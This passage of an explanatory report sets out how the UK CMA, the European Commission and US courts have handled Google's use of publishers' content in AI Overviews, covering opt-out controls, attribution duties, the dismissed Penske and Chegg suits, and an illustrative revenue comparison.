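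Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, who also responded to the CMA, doubted that an opt-out would work and called for mandatory licensing. An EU copyright directive gave publishers the right to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee, but Davies and Cohen argued that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined that right. The new opt-out could fail in the same way if publishers need the visits from AI answers more than Google needs any one publisher.

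### What the UK regulator requires

The UK is the only one of the three main jurisdictions where a regulator or court has imposed rules on how Google uses publishers' work in AI answers. The table lists the main legal steps.

| Date | Jurisdiction | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | US | Penske Media sues Google over AI Overviews |
| 10 October 2025 | UK | The CMA designates Google as having "strategic market status" in search |
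| 9 December 2025 | EU | The European Commission opens its inquiry |
| 28 January 2026 | UK | The CMA begins consulting on rules for publishers' content |
| 20 March 2026 | US | A judge dismisses a suit by two local newspaper publishers |
| 3 June 2026 | UK | The CMA imposes the publisher rules |
| 17 June 2026 | UK | The CMA imposes rules on fair ranking |
| 30 September 2026 | US | The same judge dismisses the Penske and Chegg suits |
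| 3 December 2026 | UK | Most of the publisher rules take effect |
| 3 March 2027 | UK | Deadline for controls over single pages |

The designation, which the CMA records in *Google's general search and search advertising services*, allows the regulator to set rules for Google's search business. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lists five duties. Two cover the opt-out controls and the data on clicks and impressions. The other three require Google to attribute publishers' content clearly, explain how its AI uses that content and explain its approach to attribution.

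The CMA's rules on control cover more than the switch Google described in June, because they apply to training models for AI answers as well as to grounding. Google does not have to remove content that a model was trained on before the publisher opted out. It may not get round an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site, but it may use open-source datasets that contain the same articles. Many publishers objected to this exception, but the CMA kept it because anyone can use those datasets.

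The CMA's rules also protect publishers outside the UK, but only for AI features shown to people in the UK. Under them, an American newspaper could demand that Google keep its work out of an answer shown in London, but not one shown in New York. The CMA also added a rule against retaliation, in case publishers feared that Google would rank them lower in other countries.

Google argued that control over single pages would require constant crawling and give searchers an inconsistent experience. The CMA found no evidence that page-level control would need more crawling, and Google later accepted that such control was feasible within nine months. Google also warned of "free-riding" if publishers could refuse training but accept grounding outside Search, because they would keep the traffic from its AI products without contributing to the models behind them. The CMA did not require separate controls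 for training and grounding outside Search, though mainly because it saw no evidence that publishers needed them.

Many publishers had asked for a stronger measure, a separate AI crawler that they could block themselves and whose collection they could see. With a switch, they have to trust Google to respect their choice. The CMA judged the two options about equally effective and chose the switch as the more proportionate. It pointed out that a separate crawler would not stop Google passing pages between its internal systems, so the regulator would have to check in either case. The PPA, which represents magazine publishers, welcomed the page-level controls but said the CMA had left out some of its key recommendations.

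The attribution duty relates most closely to the October link changes. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and give people "a clear means" of reaching it. The duty doesn't set a minimum number of links or specify where they should go. It also lets Google consider design and the searcher's experience. Google could cite the October links as evidence that it complies, whatever its reasons for introducing them.

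Google opposed the duty. It argued that it already had good reason to credit its sources, and that the duty might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links, which could make the answers worse and reduce clicks. The CMA accepted that prescribing a design carried risks, but considered the duty necessary for publishers to trust that Google would credit them.

The CMA may check the results using data on how often links appear in AI answers and how many there are, figures Google left out of its October announcement. Google must report to the CMA every six months for the first year, and the CMA expects to require it to publish a summary. Publishers could learn a lot from that summary if it includes the link counts, but Google can keep detailed metrics in the confidential version.

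The rules imposed on 17 June affect which sites get links. According to the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google must rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. A publisher that opted out and then fell in the ordinary results could rely on these rules as well as the ones for publishers. The CMA is still considering further rules for Google on user choice. It published the consultation responses on 26 October in *Google’s general search services* (2026).

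### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Google on 9 December 2025, under the EU treaty's ban on abusing a dominant market position. The main concern is that Google may have imposed unfair terms on publishers or given itself privileged access to their content (SCL, *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that regulators were also examining whether Google trains its models on YouTube videos while shutting out rival AI developers.

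Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation" in a very competitive market, and that Europeans deserve the latest technology. Strong competition among AI companies would not fully answer the Commission's case, which is partly that Google has an advantage over the others. Rival chatbot companies may have to pay newspapers for articles that Google already collects for Search.

The inquiry still appears to be open. According to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*, the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it. Opening the inquiry was not a finding that Google broke the law. The Commission was concerned at the start that publishers were not properly compensated for the use of their content and could not refuse it. Where the June switch is available to European publishers, it could weaken the concern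 about refusal, but it does not address compensation.

### The American lawsuits

In September 2025 Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Billboard* and *Variety*, became the first major American publisher to sue Google over AI Overviews, according to Claims Journal's *Rolling Stone, Billboard Owner Penske Sues Google Over AI Overviews* (2025). Penske complained that Google would include its sites in search results only if Google could also use their articles in AI summaries. Without the power to set this condition, Penske argued, Google would have to pay for the articles. Chegg, an education company, had filed a similar suit earlier in the year.

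Both companies relied partly on reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company agrees to sell something only if the customer supplies something in return. They argued that Google was "selling" search traffic and "buying" content. Penske Media's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 12 February, also accused Google of unlawfully maintaining its monopoly and of tying, which means making people take one product to get another. PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google’s forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* describes how Penske contrasted the alleged arrangement with the older exchange of content for visitors.

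In its motion to dismiss Penske's suit, Google argued that AI Overviews were a lawful improvement to its product and that there was no coercion, tying or harm to competition, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026). Google had earlier argued against Chegg that publishers choose whether to make their content available to its search index. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss Chegg’s US antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025) reports that Google also argued that the complaint failed because Chegg did not claim to compete with it.

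On 30 September 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Penske's and Chegg's suits against Google. He had seemed open to the publishers' case at a hearing in August, when he asked whether Google's monopoly gave it an unfair advantage in using content that its competitors had to pay millions for. Search Engine Journal had concluded that Penske's suit might survive.

The publishers had shown only that they expected visitors in return for their content, and Judge Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement". Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*, reports that Mehta found no negotiated terms, commitments or messages that would show a bargain. The publishers let Google crawl their sites automatically. Mehta added that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers whose content Google "takes and repurposes without compensation".

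In dismissing the Penske Media lawsuit, Judge Mehta found that these publishers had not plausibly alleged an agreement, which leaves open whether a different claim about AI Overviews could succeed. Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, read the ruling too broadly in reporting that antitrust laws do not apply to AI Overviews of news stories. Neither company appears to have appealed.

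Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, called the decision publishers' second major setback of the year. The first came on 20 March, when Mehta granted Google's request to dismiss a proposed class action by Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, which own local news outlets in Arkansas and Mississippi. They had accused Google of monopolising the markets for search and online news, partly through its AI features. Mehta ruled that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and had not plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026).

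Mehta also ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, as PPC Land notes in *Judge dismisses newspaper publishers’ antitrust case against Google*. Despite that ruling, publishers still had to connect the monopoly to a specific legal wrong against them. Jason Kint, who heads the trade body Digital Content Next, complained that the harm publishers raised in the government's case had gone unaddressed, and that their own suits had now failed too.

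The opt-out may make future suits harder for publishers to win. When Penske filed its complaint, a publisher could not leave AI Overviews and keep its full listings in Search. Where the opt-out is available, Google can answer that publishers are free to leave. Publishers would then have to argue that they have no real choice because they would lose too many visits by leaving.

### Comparing the remedies

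Suppose the refund guide gets 10,000 visits a month from links in AI answers and earns two cents from each, or $200 a month (all figures here are invented). If better links bring 50% more clicks, and none of the new visitors would have come anyway, the guide earns another $100. It still earns nothing from travellers who read the answer without clicking, even though its text helped them.

A fixed payment of $150 a month would be worth more to the guide than the better links, and would continue if clicks fell. But it would not bring the guide any new readers, which matters to a site that hopes people will subscribe or come back. A publisher could also become dependent on a contract that Google might not renew.

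If the guide opts out, it loses the $200. Perhaps 3,000 of those 10,000 visitors would click its ordinary listing instead, cutting the loss to $140. Opting out then makes financial sense only if the guide can earn more than $140 a month some other way, such as by persuading Google to pay for its return. Google is unlikely to do that for one guide among hundreds. It has more reason to pay a large news organisation with exclusive reporting, so the bargaining power the CMA hopes to create will probably go mostly to the biggest publishers, while small sites that nobody offers to pay still have to rely on people clicking their links.
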